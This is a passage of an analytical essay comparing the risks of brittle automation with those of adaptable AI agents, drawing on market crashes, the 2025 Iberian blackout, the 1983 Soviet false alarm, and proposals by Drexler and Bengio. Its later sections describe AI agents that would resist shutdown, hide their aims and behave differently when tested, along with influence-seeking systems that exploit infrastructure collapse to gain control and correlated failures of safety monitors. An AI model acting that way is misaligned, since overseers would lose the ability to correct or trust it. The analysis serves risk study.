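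Suppose two roads lead into a city, and a trip on either takes 10 minutes plus one minute for every 100 cars. If 600 drivers habitually take the first road and 400 the second, their trips take 16 and 14 minutes. If every driver instead uses an app that picks whichever road was faster the day before, all 1,000 take the second road, and the trip takes 20 minutes. The next day they all take the first road, and it again takes 20 minutes. Each app responds to the latest evidence, but the drivers were better off with their habits. If only a tenth of the drivers on the slower road switch each day, starting from the original split, the roads carry 486 and 514 cars after two days, and both trips take about 15 minutes.

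A cleverer app might predict that the other drivers will switch and advise its own driver to stay. But if every app makes the same prediction, all the drivers stay. Differences between the apps' predictions would help on these roads by spreading the cars out.

Systems can also learn from data that their own actions have distorted. Suppose the sandwich shop's program finally adjusts to the rival kiosk by cutting its forecast to 75. The kiosk then closes, and 150 passengers want a sandwich. The shop makes and sells only 75, so retraining on its sales records keeps the forecast at 75. In a market, a model that predicts a rise may prompt enough buying to raise the price, and its developers will then train the next version on data in which the prediction was right.

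*Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* (Meng and Chen, 2026) models this process. Its feedback gain increases with the share of investors who use AI, the similarity of the information AI gives them, and how much AI predictions affect the outcomes they predict. Using American fund managers' holdings from 2013 to 2024, Meng and Chen estimated the gain at 0.15 to 0.35, which would make extreme losses 18–54% larger. Kohli's simulation of AI advisers gave a gain of only about 0.06. Meng and Chen's estimate depends heavily on their assumptions. They inferred from the growing similarity of managers' portfolios that about 70% of managers used AI, but portfolios can become similar for other reasons, such as the popularity of large technology companies.

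Learning systems may also discover strategies that their owners never intended. The simulated pricing programs described earlier learned to keep prices high without an agreement, and Winston Wei Dou and Itay Goldstein of the Wharton School, with Yan Ji, found something similar among AI speculators in a simulated financial market. Some speculators learned to keep trading restrained and profitable by punishing rivals who traded too aggressively. Others developed the same restraint without punishing rivals, because their learning was biased in the same way.

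Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) describes newer research by Dou and Goldstein on how informed AI speculators could coordinate to manipulate *positive-feedback investors*, who buy when prices rise and sell when they fall. The basic idea is older than AI. If a speculator knows that others will buy after a 5% rise, it can buy enough to cause the rise, wait for them to buy and then sell to them at a higher price. Portfolio insurance and simple risk rules also make investors sell after a fall. A few adaptable traders could therefore make a market more dangerous for brittle systems by learning to exploit their rules.

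The Bank of England's Jonathan Hall has warned about this combination of problems for several years. In *Monsters in the deep?* (Hall, 2024), a speech about AI in financial markets, he discussed *deep trading agents*, neural networks that turn market data directly into orders. According to FIN.'s *BoE looks at AI and financial stability*, the two main risks he saw were that such agents could make markets brittle and highly correlated, and that their incentives could diverge from the public good. The second risk is closer to agentic risk than to brittleness. For example, the Bank's Financial Policy Committee suggested in April 2025 that a model might learn that it profits from market stress and then act to make stress more likely.

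Hall's speech of November 2026 extended the warning to autonomous agents. Jakubowski reported that Hall thought they could also amplify volatility. A loss of buyers may be part of that danger. Suppose several firms' agents keep quoting prices during a crash and lose heavily. Each agent may learn, like the Q-learning programs in the ECB experiment, to withdraw at the first sign of trouble. There would then be fewer buyers during the next small shock, even though no firm had changed its agent's instructions.

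Agents that reason well can also tighten coupling by acting fast. An agent that moves its owner's savings to safety within seconds may be doing what the owner wants. But Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr warned in November 2026 that legitimate agents working for ordinary bank customers could accelerate bank runs and overwhelm existing safeguards, according to CNA's *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system*.

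Most of this remains a forecast. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports on a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority in which 80% of the 105 firms that answered in full had deployed AI agents, but mostly to support decisions that people make and carry out. Those people can slow the process down, unless they simply approve whatever the agent suggests.

### How much similarity could cancel a gain in accuracy

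On this evidence, more capable models are likely to reduce each system's error in many unfamiliar situations. But they may increase the correlation between systems, especially when everyone uses the best models and reads the same information. They could weaken coupling by finding substitutes for a missing supplier, or strengthen it by reacting to one another faster and in ways nobody has tested.

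The formula allows a rough comparison of these effects. If the correlation rose from Ross and colleagues' 0.48 to 1, so that all systems erred identically, √r would rise by about 44%, which a 31% cut in each system's error would offset. Greater similarity alone is therefore unlikely to cancel a large improvement in accuracy. If the gain also rose from Kohli's 0.06 to 0.35, the top of Meng and Chen's range, each system's error would have to fall by a little over half, which is demanding but not absurd. Unlike the effect of similarity, the disruption from coupling grows without bound as the gain approaches 1.

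This calculation treats s as a single number, which makes the capable models look better than it should. Their errors may be small in most new situations but very large in a few, such as when everyone receives the same convincing falsehood. An average over many ordinary surprises would hide these large errors, much as the average loss from familiar sparks hid the tuned forest's weakness.

Firms may also respond to better forecasts by cutting their reserves to save money. Suppose better programs reduce the typical error in the sandwich bakery's total forecast from 200 sandwiches to 100, so the bakery keeps enough spare bread for 300 sandwiches instead of 600. It runs short on ordinary days no more often than before. But if an unforeseen event brings orders for 500 extra sandwiches, the bakery can no longer fill them all, as it could have with the old reserve.

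## What would turn a disruption into a catastrophe

People repaired or absorbed almost every failure described so far, often within a day. This is a serious objection to the idea that brittle automation could cause a catastrophe, with thousands of deaths or an essential service lost for weeks. The table lists the main cases and the April 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal.

| Case | How long it lasted | Loss | How people recovered |
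|---|---|---|---|
| Flash Crash, 2010 | About half an hour | $1 trillion of market value, mostly regained | A five-second halt, then buyers returned |
| Knight Capital, 2012 | 45 minutes | Over $460 million | Outside investors rescued the firm |
| Penny prices on Amazon, 2014 | An hour, plus a few more to restore prices | Up to $30,000 for one seller | Amazon cancelled most orders |
| Chip shortage, 2020–22 | Well over a year | An estimated 7.7 million cars in 2021 | Supply caught up as demand cooled |
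| Zillow Offers, 2021 | Months | About $304 million in one quarter | Zillow closed the programme |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | 78 minutes to withdraw the update, days to repair some computers | 8.5 million computers crashed | Staff repaired many by hand |
| Iberian blackout, 2025 | Up to about 17 hours | Over 50 million people without power | Neighbouring grids and hydroelectric plants |
| Amazon Web Services, 2025 | Three hours to most of a day | Many companies' services offline | Staff restored a record by hand |
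| San Francisco robotaxis, 2025 | An evening | Blocked streets, one ambulance 40 minutes late | Most cars drove on, people retrieved the rest |

The chip shortage lasted longest, but software was a minor cause, and people could keep driving their old cars. In several other cases the loss was mainly money. The blackout is the only case in which a whole population lost something it needed every hour.

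### Days of stock and days to restore

Four conditions would make a disruption far more dangerous: people need the service to stay alive or healthy, the failure outlasts their reserves, the fallback is gone or depends on the same system, and repair requires something the failure has made unavailable.

Suppose 100 hospitals each hold ten days' stock of a drug that patients need daily, and the software that arranges deliveries fails at all of them. Staff can reconnect ten hospitals a day to the distributor by hand. For each hospital,

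days without the drug = days to restore deliveries − days of stock

or zero if the stock lasts longer. Staff reconnect the last hospitals at the end of the tenth day, just as the stock runs out, so no patient misses a dose.

Now suppose the staff relied on the same software for their lists of addresses and orders, and without it they can reconnect only five hospitals a day. After ten days, half the hospitals have no deliveries and no stock. Five of them go without the drug for one day, five for two days, and so on up to ten days, for a total of

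5 × (1 + 2 + … + 10) = 275 hospital-days.

Halving the speed of repair raises the loss from zero to 275 hospital-days. If the staff work at the original speed but each hospital holds only five days' stock, the loss is 10 × (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5) = 150 hospital-days. The harm to patients may grow faster than these totals, because many people can safely miss one dose but not ten. If only one hospital had lost its deliveries, the other 99 could have lent it some of their stock.

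Hurricane Maria brought all four conditions to Puerto Rico, at least in part, in September 2017. The storm wrecked much of the electricity grid, along with roads and phone masts that repair crews needed, and people had to run emergency generators for months. Reconnecting the last customers took about 11 months, and officials estimate that the storm and its aftermath killed nearly 3,000 people. Software failures usually leave power lines and factories standing, so people can restart them once they fix or bypass the software. For brittle automation to do comparable harm, something else would have to slow the repairs, such as damaged equipment, lost records or a shortage of people who can do the work by hand.

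### How the Iberian grid collapsed

At 12:33 p.m. on 28 April 2025, the grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed. ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's grid operators, appointed 49 experts to investigate, and they published their final report in March 2026. ENTSO-E's accompanying briefing, *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), describes the blackout as Europe's most severe in over 20 years and the first caused by excessive voltage.

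Operators have to keep voltage within limits because excessive voltage damages equipment. They do this largely with *reactive power*, energy that alternating current carries back and forth without delivering it to customers. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage nearby, and equipment that supplies it raises the voltage. A long line that carries little electricity tends to supply reactive power.

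In the half-hour before the collapse, power flows twice swung back and forth across the grid. Operators in Spain and France calmed the swings by cutting exports and reconnecting lines, as their shared protocol prescribed. These measures left many lines carrying less electricity, so the voltage rose, though it stayed within the permitted range.

Many of Spain's wind and solar plants ran at a fixed *power factor*, which means that they absorbed reactive power in constant proportion to the electricity they generated. Albustami and Taha (2025), in *The Iberian Blackout*, give the arithmetic. At a power factor of 0.98,

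reactive power absorbed ≈ 0.2 × electricity generated

Between 12:32:00 and 12:32:48, large renewable plants reduced their output by about 500 megawatts and therefore absorbed about 100 megavars less reactive power, which raised the voltage further. A plant set to control voltage would have absorbed more as the voltage rose. The fixed rule did not include voltage, just as the fund's selling program in the Flash Crash did not include price.

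At 12:32:57 a transformer near Granada disconnected automatically because of high voltage, cutting off 355 megawatts of generation. The plants behind it had been absorbing 165 megavars of reactive power, so the voltage rose again. Nineteen seconds later another 727 megawatts disconnected near Badajoz, and 928 more followed within about two seconds. Each disconnection protected some equipment but raised the voltage at other plants, which then disconnected too. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* reports that the Spanish and Portuguese grids began to lose synchronization with the rest of Europe at 12:33:19. Five seconds later the last link to France disconnected.

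Spain left little margin between the highest voltage it allowed on its grid and the voltage at which plants could disconnect. Most of Europe keeps its 400-kilovolt lines below 420 kilovolts, but Spain allowed up to 435, and plants only had to stay connected up to 435 or 440, depending on their age. Some disconnected below the level the rules required, or without the short delay that would have let a brief spike pass. The high-voltage grid near Granada was at only 417.9 kilovolts just before the transformer disconnected. Albustami and Taha explain that protective devices often measure the voltage inside a plant or its local network, so operators who watch the main lines may see normal readings while plants are about to disconnect.

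### Defences against a different emergency

Like the forest planned around familiar sparks, the grid's automatic defences protected well against the hazard they were designed for, a shortage of generation. A shortage makes the frequency of the current fall, and the defences respond by disconnecting customers. They worked as designed, but disconnecting customers does not lower a high voltage and can raise it. Red Eléctrica (2025), which operates Spain's grid, acknowledged that its defences could not isolate an incident of this kind.

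Human operators were too slow to lower the voltage. They could have done so with shunt reactors, which absorb reactive power, but they had to switch these on by hand. About 58% of the reactors' capacity was connected at 12:32. Operators had disconnected some reactors when the voltage dipped during the earlier swings, and had no time to reconnect them. In the last 38 seconds, only automatic voltage control equipment could have limited the rise.

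### How power returned

Most large power stations need outside electricity to start. Engineers began with power from France and Morocco and from hydroelectric plants that can start on their own, Balkan Green Energy News reported. Attempts to rebuild the grid from local plants failed in several regions, including Galicia and Andalusia, and engineers had to bring in power from neighbouring areas. Voice communication failures at power stations and local distribution companies slowed the work. Engineers finished restoring Portugal's grid at 12:22 a.m. and Spain's transmission grid at about 4 a.m.

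Restoring power in Spain depended partly on systems the blackout had disabled, but the rest of Europe could still send electricity. If the French grid had also collapsed, Spain would have had to rely much more on local restarts, several of which failed. The blackout might then have lasted days, though nobody can tell from this one event. Automatic disconnections spread the blackout, but they probably also shortened it by protecting equipment that engineers needed for the restart.

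### Fixed settings and bad rules

The blackout supports part of the worry about brittle automation. Many machines were using settings that suited ordinary days, and when a disturbance reached them all, their responses made it worse faster than people could act.

The collapse is much weaker evidence that the machines needed adaptability. The expert panel did not blame a learned model. Its main technical remedies are improved fixed rules, like a home thermostat's, that would make plants respond to voltage and reactors switch automatically. Part of the trouble was too little automation, since people were still switching the reactors by hand.

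Institutions probably mattered more than the plants' lack of adaptability. *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout*, by the UK Energy Research Centre (UKERC, 2026), points out that renewable plants could have controlled voltage but Spanish rules did not require them to. Red Eléctrica had noticed this and was waiting for regulators to approve a change. It had also engaged fossil-fuelled power stations to control voltage, but some appear to have done so badly, and the rules set no financial penalty for poor performance. In the panel's simulations, a larger reserve of reactive power could have prevented the cascade.

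No one can say exactly how much each cause contributed. Missing data prevented the panel from finding out why some plants disconnected, according to pv magazine.

### The false alarm of 1983

Engineers could restart the Iberian grid, but a nuclear strike on a city cannot be reversed. When an action is irreversible, the time to restore is infinite, so no stock is large enough to cover it. A single brittle judgement could then cause a catastrophe if people or machines acted on it.

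Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was commanding a bunker south of Moscow where officers checked warnings from Soviet satellites. The computers reported that the United States had launched a missile, then four more. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, think the cause was probably sunlight reflected from high clouds. The satellites detected missiles by the infrared glow of their exhaust, and viewed the American missile fields at a grazing angle so that the atmosphere would absorb most of the sunlight reflected from below. Near the equinox, however, the Sun could line up with the satellite and the missile fields so that, at this same angle, clouds reflected sunlight towards the satellite and produced much stronger false signals.

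Petrov had knowledge that the software did not use. He expected any American attack to be massive, and decided that nobody starts a war with five missiles. According to Chatham House, he also knew from experience that the warning systems were patchy, so he reported the alarm as false. The software could not adapt its reasoning in this way, although Petrov's reasoning depended on an assumption about American strategy that might have been wrong.

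It is doubtful that the Soviet Union would have launched its missiles on a satellite warning alone, although the popular story that Petrov prevented a nuclear war assumes it would have. It had organised its forces mainly to absorb an attack and then retaliate, and several levels of command above Petrov would have assessed the alarm. The most drastic step they were likely to take was a *preliminary command*, which would have made the forces ready to receive a launch order. Commanders would then probably have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. Chatham House also describes a preliminary command, not a launch, as the step that Petrov's report made less likely.

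Forden and colleagues are less reassuring, because they consider it unclear who could have authorised a launch at the time and think the alarm may have gone to the General Staff automatically. Political tension was high, and even a preliminary command would have removed one of the barriers to war. Still, the claim that this well-documented false alarm nearly caused a war is an inference about what people would have done next.

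The following year, the Soviet Union apparently began using a satellite in a different orbit as a backup. The two viewing angles were so different that clouds could not dazzle both satellites at once.

### A story about mediocre AI

*Slopworld 2035*, a short story with a commentary by its author, imagines a society that gradually removes people like Petrov. A company replaces nearly all of an architecture firm's staff with a chatbot. The chatbot's buildings look good in pictures and are cheap to design but are miserable to live in. Other industries do the same, dismissing air traffic controllers and experts on electricity and logistics. Crashes, blackouts and shortages follow, and few people are left who know how to fix the mistakes. Finally, an AI warning system that performed well in over a million hours of simulated scenarios mistakes balloons for missiles and starts a nuclear war.

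The author thinks this scenario is very unlikely, mainly because the public would object and governments would regulate long before it played out. But it requires much less capable AI than most AI takeover scenarios, and it could happen even if the AI had no harmful aims.

There is evidence for some of the steps. Lawyers have submitted court documents containing cases that a chatbot invented. The cyclone experiment with FourCastNet is a reason to distrust the million hours of simulation. The most worrying step is probably the loss of experts. In the hospital example, the fallback is for staff to arrange deliveries by hand, but a distributor that dismissed those staff years ago could not hire and train replacements in ten days.

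However, the claim that this would happen in most professions at once is conjecture. The last step also requires a government to let one program start a war without checks like those above Petrov in the Soviet chain of command in 1983.

*The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios* argues that researchers pay too little attention to disasters in which people respond incompetently to AI (ASI is artificial superintelligence). Many of its examples involve AI systems with harmful aims, so they are closer to agentic risk, but one reader's reply also applies to brittle systems. AI development needs chip factories, laboratories and much else to keep working, so a disaster caused by incompetent AI might stop further development before it killed everyone. This is a good argument against human extinction by this route but a much weaker one against a smaller catastrophe, because systems that companies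 have already installed can still fail after chip production stops.

### Whether small harms accumulate

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) gives a more general account of how AI might cause a collapse without one decisive failure. On its *accumulative* hypothesis, smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until some trigger causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. The paper contrasts this with the *decisive* hypothesis, on which the danger is an abrupt event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system.

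Her illustration is set in 2040 and combines manipulation, insecure devices, surveillance, economic instability and the loss of rights. Criminals take over household devices and use them to attack power grids. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Much of the harm comes from people who misuse AI, or from AI that works well enough to replace workers, so brittleness would be only one contributor.

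Whether harms accumulate depends on how fully a society recovers between them. Suppose a country stores 30 days' supply of grain, each disruption uses up five days' supply, and the country replaces only three before the next one. The store shrinks by two days' supply each time, so only four days' supply is left when the fourteenth disruption arrives, and people go hungry even though this disruption is no larger than the first. If the country replaced all five days' supply each time, it could withstand disruptions of this size indefinitely.

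The cases in the table give mixed evidence on this point. Waymo, CrowdStrike and the American exchanges changed their procedures after their failures, which suggests that disruptions can leave a system stronger. However, Power Magazine reported that the causes of the Iberian blackout were remarkably similar to those of a 2024 grid failure in southeast Europe. The panel had to amend two recommendations from the earlier investigation. Kasirzadeh describes one way a catastrophe could happen, but she does not try to estimate the threshold for collapse, and her account gives no basis for saying how likely a catastrophe is.

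If small harms can accumulate, regulators may be focusing on the wrong systems. The EU's AI Act links systemic risk to the most advanced general-purpose models, and presumes that a model has the relevant capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2025) argues that this may miss smaller systems embedded in critical infrastructure. It proposes judging systemic risk by the scale of the harm, whether it exceeds the sum of the harms to individuals, whether it is reversible, and how complex connections might spread it. By these criteria, a small program that arranges deliveries for every hospital could pose a greater systemic risk than a very large model that nobody depends on.

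### What a short record can show

None of the failures in the table was a catastrophe, but the record is too short for this to be very reassuring. Suppose fast, connected automation has been widespread for about 15 years, and the chance of a catastrophe was 10% in each of them. The chance of getting through all 15 without one would be

0.9¹⁵ ≈ 21%

So even a rate this high is compatible with the record. At 1% a year, the chance of 15 clean years would be 86%, so we can hardly use the record to distinguish a risk of 1% a year from no risk. The rate may also be changing, because companies are automating more tasks and may be keeping smaller reserves.

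Estimating the frequency of large failures from that of small ones requires knowing how quickly frequency falls as size grows. Suppose a failure that deprives a million people of a service for a day happens once a year. If failures ten times as large are a tenth as frequent, one a thousand times as large will happen about once in 1,000 years. If they are a third as frequent, it will happen about once in 27 years. We can't tell which figure is closer from a handful of cases that people remember because they were dramatic.

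Large failures also may not follow the pattern of small ones. In the hospital example, a failure causes no loss if staff repair it within ten days, so the records could show no losses at all before one of 275 hospital-days. But some barriers stop large failures from growing. The Iberian collapse only briefly affected a small part of southern France, and the rest of Europe had no significant disturbance.

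Electricity has a longer record. Keith Bell, quoted by UKERC, says that one or two major outages happen somewhere in the world each year, on average, and that each affects a large region or a whole country. Outages that last for weeks have usually followed physical destruction, as in Puerto Rico. This suggests that a software failure alone would rarely leave a country without power for that long, provided engineers still have the knowledge and equipment to restart the grid.

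People can check how prepared they are without waiting for a rare disaster. A hospital can count its days of stock, and its suppliers can practise arranging deliveries by hand to find out how long it takes. The Iberian panel recommended realistic tests, at least every three years, of whether power stations can restart without outside electricity. It also recommended at least 24 hours of backup communications for grid operators and important power stations.

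## Does limiting AI's adaptability exchange one danger for another?

A government that feared capable AI agents might permit only systems that repeat learned skills. Hospitals, markets and power grids would then depend on programs that cannot work out what to do when conditions change. Two detailed proposals for limited AI avoid part of this problem, because neither simply recommends systems that adapt badly.

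### Bounded services

Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) proposes a collection of AI services, rather than the single agent that many discussions imagine improving itself and pursuing its own goals. Each service does a bounded task, such as translating a document or designing a machine part, with limited resources and time, and seeking power would only interfere with that work.

Drexler separates learning from competence, much as Chollet does. The two normally go together in humans, but an AI developer can release a system that does a task well and learns nothing further. General ability then comes from services that build, test and release a new system when a new task appears. The whole arrangement can adapt even if every installed system is frozen, but only as fast as these services can develop and release updates.

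Pooling experience shortens this delay. Drexler points out that a thousand self-driving cars gather experience a thousand times as fast as one, and that the developer can update all of them after a rare event. Suppose each car in a fleet of 1,000 meets an odd road layout about once in 1,000 days, and an update takes a week. About seven cars would get the layout wrong before the fleet could handle it. If each car had to learn separately, there would be about 1,000 mistakes.

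A blackout reaches all 1,000 cars on the same evening, so all of them may respond wrongly before the first update arrives. Pooled learning therefore protects well against surprises that come one at a time but poorly against correlated failure. The same is true of having systems request human advice, another measure Drexler favours. This worked without much trouble for Waymo's cars until too many of them sent requests at once.

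Drexler thought that with bounded services, extreme risks might be relatively avoidable, but conventional risks, including failures, could arrive sooner than expected and perhaps in more acute forms. He also warned that people could use the services to build dangerous agents, and that interacting services might together start to behave like an agent.

### An AI that answers questions without pursuing goals

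Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, identify three components of agency: intelligence, goals, and *affordances* (the actions available to a system). They argue that an AI needs all three to escape human control, so removing any one would prevent most such dangers. They do not propose to limit the intelligence of their "Scientist AI", but it would have no goals and could only report probabilities.

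The design has two parts. A world model proposes theories that could explain the data and gives more weight to those that are simple and fit well. An inference machine then answers questions by averaging over the theories. Ordinary training might settle on either of the sandwich shop's two formulas, "0.1 × passengers" or "10 × trains", because both fit the data equally well. A Scientist AI would keep both, so in the tourist slump it would report that sales might be about 30 or about 150, and the owner would at least know that the forecast was unreliable.

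This directly addresses one cause of brittleness. Bengio and colleagues also want to use the world model to generate artificial training examples of rare, dangerous situations. Neither measure would help much with the rival kiosk unless one of the theories allowed for competitors.

They also suggest using a Scientist AI as a *guardrail*, which estimates the chance that another system's proposed action will cause harm and blocks it if the chance is too high. Suppose two theories are equally plausible, and an action has no chance of causing harm under one and a 10% chance under the other. The average is 5%, so a guardrail with a 1% limit blocks the action. This is sensible for a single dangerous action. After a distribution shift, however, more theories may look plausible, and the guardrail may start to block ordinary actions as well. If thousands of firms used the same guardrail, they could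 all stop on the same day, much as the market makers' programs did in the Flash Crash.

The Scientist AI was still a research plan in 2025. Researchers had tested the necessary methods only on short theories about particular subjects, using neural networks much smaller than the leading ones. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a user could turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do next and carrying out the answers.

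They come closest to relying on incapacity for safety when they discuss narrow agents, such as a system that only drives cars. Such an agent might be safe enough to operate because it lacks the abilities needed to escape control. Even then, they suggest adding a Scientist AI as a guardrail so the narrow agent would not have to handle problems alone.

### Four kinds of system

Agency and adaptability can each be present or absent, which gives four cases. Both come in degrees, so real systems often fall between these cases.

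| | Adapts poorly | Adapts well |
|---|---|---|
| **Acts without approval** | The fund's selling program in the Flash Crash. It can do great harm before anyone steps in. | An agent that runs a company's purchasing and finds new suppliers by itself. It may pursue aims its owner never intended. |
| **Only gives answers** | A weather model that cannot forecast a record storm. Many people may rely on the same wrong answer. | A Scientist AI. People may misuse it or turn it into an agent. |

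Making an agent less adaptable reduces some agentic risk but makes the agent more brittle. An AI system can stay adaptable without the power to act, but then somebody has to act on its answers. Suppose deliveries to 100 hospitals fail, and an adaptable adviser works out new routes for all of them within minutes. If a manager needs half an hour to check and approve each route, one manager needs 50 hours to approve them all, so the hospitals depend on having enough managers.

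### The argument for an exchange

The worry that limits on adaptability exchange one danger for another rests on five premises:

1. Organisations will deploy limited systems widely.
2. Conditions will shift.
3. The systems' failures will coincide.
4. Some of these joint failures will be catastrophic.
5. More adaptable systems would have avoided the catastrophe.

Wide deployment of brittle automation has largely happened already, since much of today's automation follows fixed rules or uses frozen models. But this also weakens the argument that limiting adaptability creates a new danger, because a limit adds fragility only where an organisation would otherwise have used something more adaptable. If a shop uses a simple repricing program because an adaptable model costs too much, banning adaptable models makes it no more fragile. A limit might reduce fragility in some places, because a firm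 that knows its software is brittle may keep a person in charge.

That conditions will shift is close to certain over a few decades.

The speech services and the 27 student programs are good evidence that failures coincide. It is less clear that limited systems would fail together more often than capable ones. Ten firms that each train a small model on their own records may have less in common than ten firms that all use the best general model, and more capable language models tend to make more similar mistakes.

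The premise that some joint failures will be catastrophic has the least direct support. No software failure described so far met all four conditions from the previous section, although the record is short.

Adaptability would have helped in some past failures, such as the robotaxi stoppage in San Francisco, but not all. Better reasoning about cyberattacks would not have prevented CrowdStrike's memory error, and better fixed rules might have been enough in the Flash Crash and the Iberian blackout. An adaptable system can also cause failures, which should be subtracted from those it prevents in any fair comparison.

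The argument is therefore strongest for systems that run an essential service, act without approval and would have been more adaptable if regulators had allowed it. It is much weaker for automation in general.

### Whether failures teach caution

An optimist may reply that brittle systems give plenty of warning because they fail in public. Donald Hobson made a similar argument in a comment on *What failure looks like*, a 2019 post by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. Hobson gave the example of an AI system that learns to control traffic lights by trial and error. It might reduce jams by making people drive in circles, since moving cars do not count as jammed, but people would notice and correct it. He expected such systems to be deployed more slowly because people would need to check that they were reliable, especially after several major failures had made people mistrustful. He also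 expected that people would be able to switch the systems off.

This is plausible for frequent, separate failures, and the changes CrowdStrike and the American exchanges made after their failures are some evidence for it. Drexler likewise expected that as AI services spread gradually, people would gain experience with problematic but not catastrophic behaviour.

Rare shifts are a harder case. Christiano suggested in the post itself that if people are good at dealing with small failures, they may never get a medium-sized warning. Organisations may also become less prepared during a quiet period. Suppose a payments company cuts its emergency staff by a tenth in every year without a serious failure. After ten quiet years, it has

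0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35%

of them left. The quiet decade gives managers good reason to trust the software in ordinary conditions, but it has also made the first large failure more dangerous.

Warnings do not always lead to a remedy in time, as the delay in changing Spain's voltage rules showed. Visible failures probably make people more careful, but mainly about the kind of failure they have just seen, as happened with Waymo after the blackout.

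### Correcting a program and correcting an agent

The strongest reason to accept some brittleness is that a brittle system does not resist correction. The sandwich program will keep making bad forecasts until somebody notices, but it will not hide them or prevent the owner from deleting it. Engineers can also rerun an ordinary program on the data from the day it failed, reproduce the error and check that their repair works.

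A capable agent may be harder to correct. An agent can achieve almost any goal more easily if it continues to exist, so one with the wrong goal may have a reason to avoid being switched off. Bengio and colleagues argue that such an agent, if it were weaker than humans, would do best to hide its aims and appear cooperative until it could succeed. They cite experiments in which AI systems deceived people. Good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence about such an agent than about a forecasting program, because the agent may be able to tell that it is being tested.

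This asymmetry is important but has limits. A brittle payment system does not resist being switched off, but a country may still be unable to switch it off because the people who depend on it need to buy food that day and have reason to object. An error can also do irreversible harm before anyone corrects it.

The evidence, however, is stronger for the danger from brittle systems. They have a long record of failures, while the claim that agents could permanently take control from humans rests mostly on theoretical arguments and experiments. Capable agents did cause real incidents in 2026, but none came close to a total loss of control. Bengio and colleagues say that the likelihood of such a loss is very hard to establish, and appeal to the *precautionary principle*, which recommends great caution where a harm would be extremely severe and its probability is unknown. The probability of a catastrophic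 automation failure is also unknown, so the principle supports caution about both dangers. It supports more caution about agents because human extinction would be worse than even a very long blackout.

### How much extra fragility would cancel the gain

A rough calculation shows how much depends on that difference in severity. Suppose that over some period, limits on AI cut the chance of a total loss, such as human extinction, from 2% to 0.2%. Suppose also that they make a large failure of fragile infrastructure more likely, and that such a failure is 5% as bad as a total loss. The limits stop being worthwhile when

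extra chance of a fragile failure = reduction in chance of total loss ÷ relative cost of a fragile failure

= 1.8% ÷ 5% = 36 percentage points.

If the chance of a failure caused by fragility were 10% without the limits, the limits would have to raise it above 46% to do more harm than good. These numbers are only illustrative, but they suggest that limits could make infrastructure considerably more fragile and still be worthwhile.

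The assumed harm, 5% of a total loss, is already high. If a total loss means the death of 8 billion people, 5% is 400 million deaths, far more than the thousands that would count as a catastrophe in the sense used here. A failure that killed 8 million people would be 0.1% as bad as a total loss, and 18 additional failures of that size would be needed to cancel the gain. Counting the future generations that extinction would prevent makes the ratio even smaller.

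The premises about catastrophe and adaptability show how demanding 36 percentage points is. Suppose there is a 60% chance of a fragile failure this severe under the limits, and adaptable systems would have avoided it in 60% of cases without causing others. The limits have then added

0.6 × 0.6 = 36 percentage points.

Little in the record of software failures supports numbers that high.

The result changes if the fragile failure is also unrecoverable. If society lost the knowledge, equipment and institutions it needs to rebuild, the failure could be about as bad as any other total loss. If it is weighted equally, an increase of only 1.8 percentage points in its probability cancels the gain. That would happen if there were a 6% chance of such a collapse with brittle systems, and adaptable systems would avoid it in 30% of those cases. Estimates of these probabilities are unlikely to be precise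 enough to rule that out.

The limits may also reduce the chance of a total loss by less than the calculation assumes, because some developers may ignore them. The infrastructure of everyone who complies would still be more fragile. If the chance of a total loss falls only from 2% to 1.6%, an increase of 8 percentage points in the chance of the 5% failure is enough to cancel the benefit.

### When the two dangers add up

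Christiano's post describes how a society could face brittleness and agentic risk at once, rather than one or the other as in the comparison so far.

In the first half of the post, AI systems become very good at achieving what people can easily measure. For example, a police system might reduce reported crime without reducing actual crime. Institutions look successful by their own figures while people gradually lose the ability to steer them.

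The second half is about systems that seek influence. Developers keep whichever version of a system performs best in training. A version that seeks influence would perform well, because doing its job well is a good way to be given more responsibility, so it could pass through training alongside systems that do as intended. Christiano did not know how often this would happen, but found it very plausible that it would happen by default.

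Such systems would have reason to cooperate while people could still replace them. But as society automated more of its work, it might become unable to recover if many automated systems failed together. Cooperation would then no longer be the best way for the systems to keep their influence. Christiano thought the collapse would probably begin during a war, natural disaster or serious cyberattack. The shock would cause a few automated systems to fail, which would worsen the disruption and expose other systems to conditions they had not been trained for. Frightened people would make further mistakes. The survivors would be left with powerful influence-seeking systems that they probably could not remove.

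The early stages might look just like an accident among brittle machines, even though some of the systems would be exploiting the breakdown. The more society depends on automation it cannot repair or replace, the less an influence-seeking system has to do to gain control.

The scenario does not attribute harm to limited AI alone. Some readers took the first half to be about narrow systems without agency, but Christiano replied that he had not meant to make such a distinction. Readers who later summarised the discussion concluded that the systems in the two halves do not differ in narrowness or agency. Christiano was also describing what failure might look like, and he said in the comments that his median expectation was that people would solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe.

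The break-even calculation can include this interaction. Suppose nine in ten fragile failures are 5% as bad as a total loss, but the tenth allows a power-seeking agent to take over. The average cost is

0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 100% = 14.5%

of a total loss, so the extra chance of a fragile failure that cancels the gain falls from 36 to about 12 percentage points. One in ten is probably too high if limits on AI are effective everywhere, since there would then be few agents capable of taking advantage. It is more reasonable if most organisations obey the limits and a few secretly build capable agents.

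Correlated failure can also weaken the safeguards against such agents. Dung and Mai (2025) point out that developers increasingly rely on several layers of protection, hoping that some will hold if others fail. They add that the protection this gives depends on how correlated the layers' failures are. An emergency that makes the software running a power grid malfunction might do the same to several of the programs monitoring AI agents.

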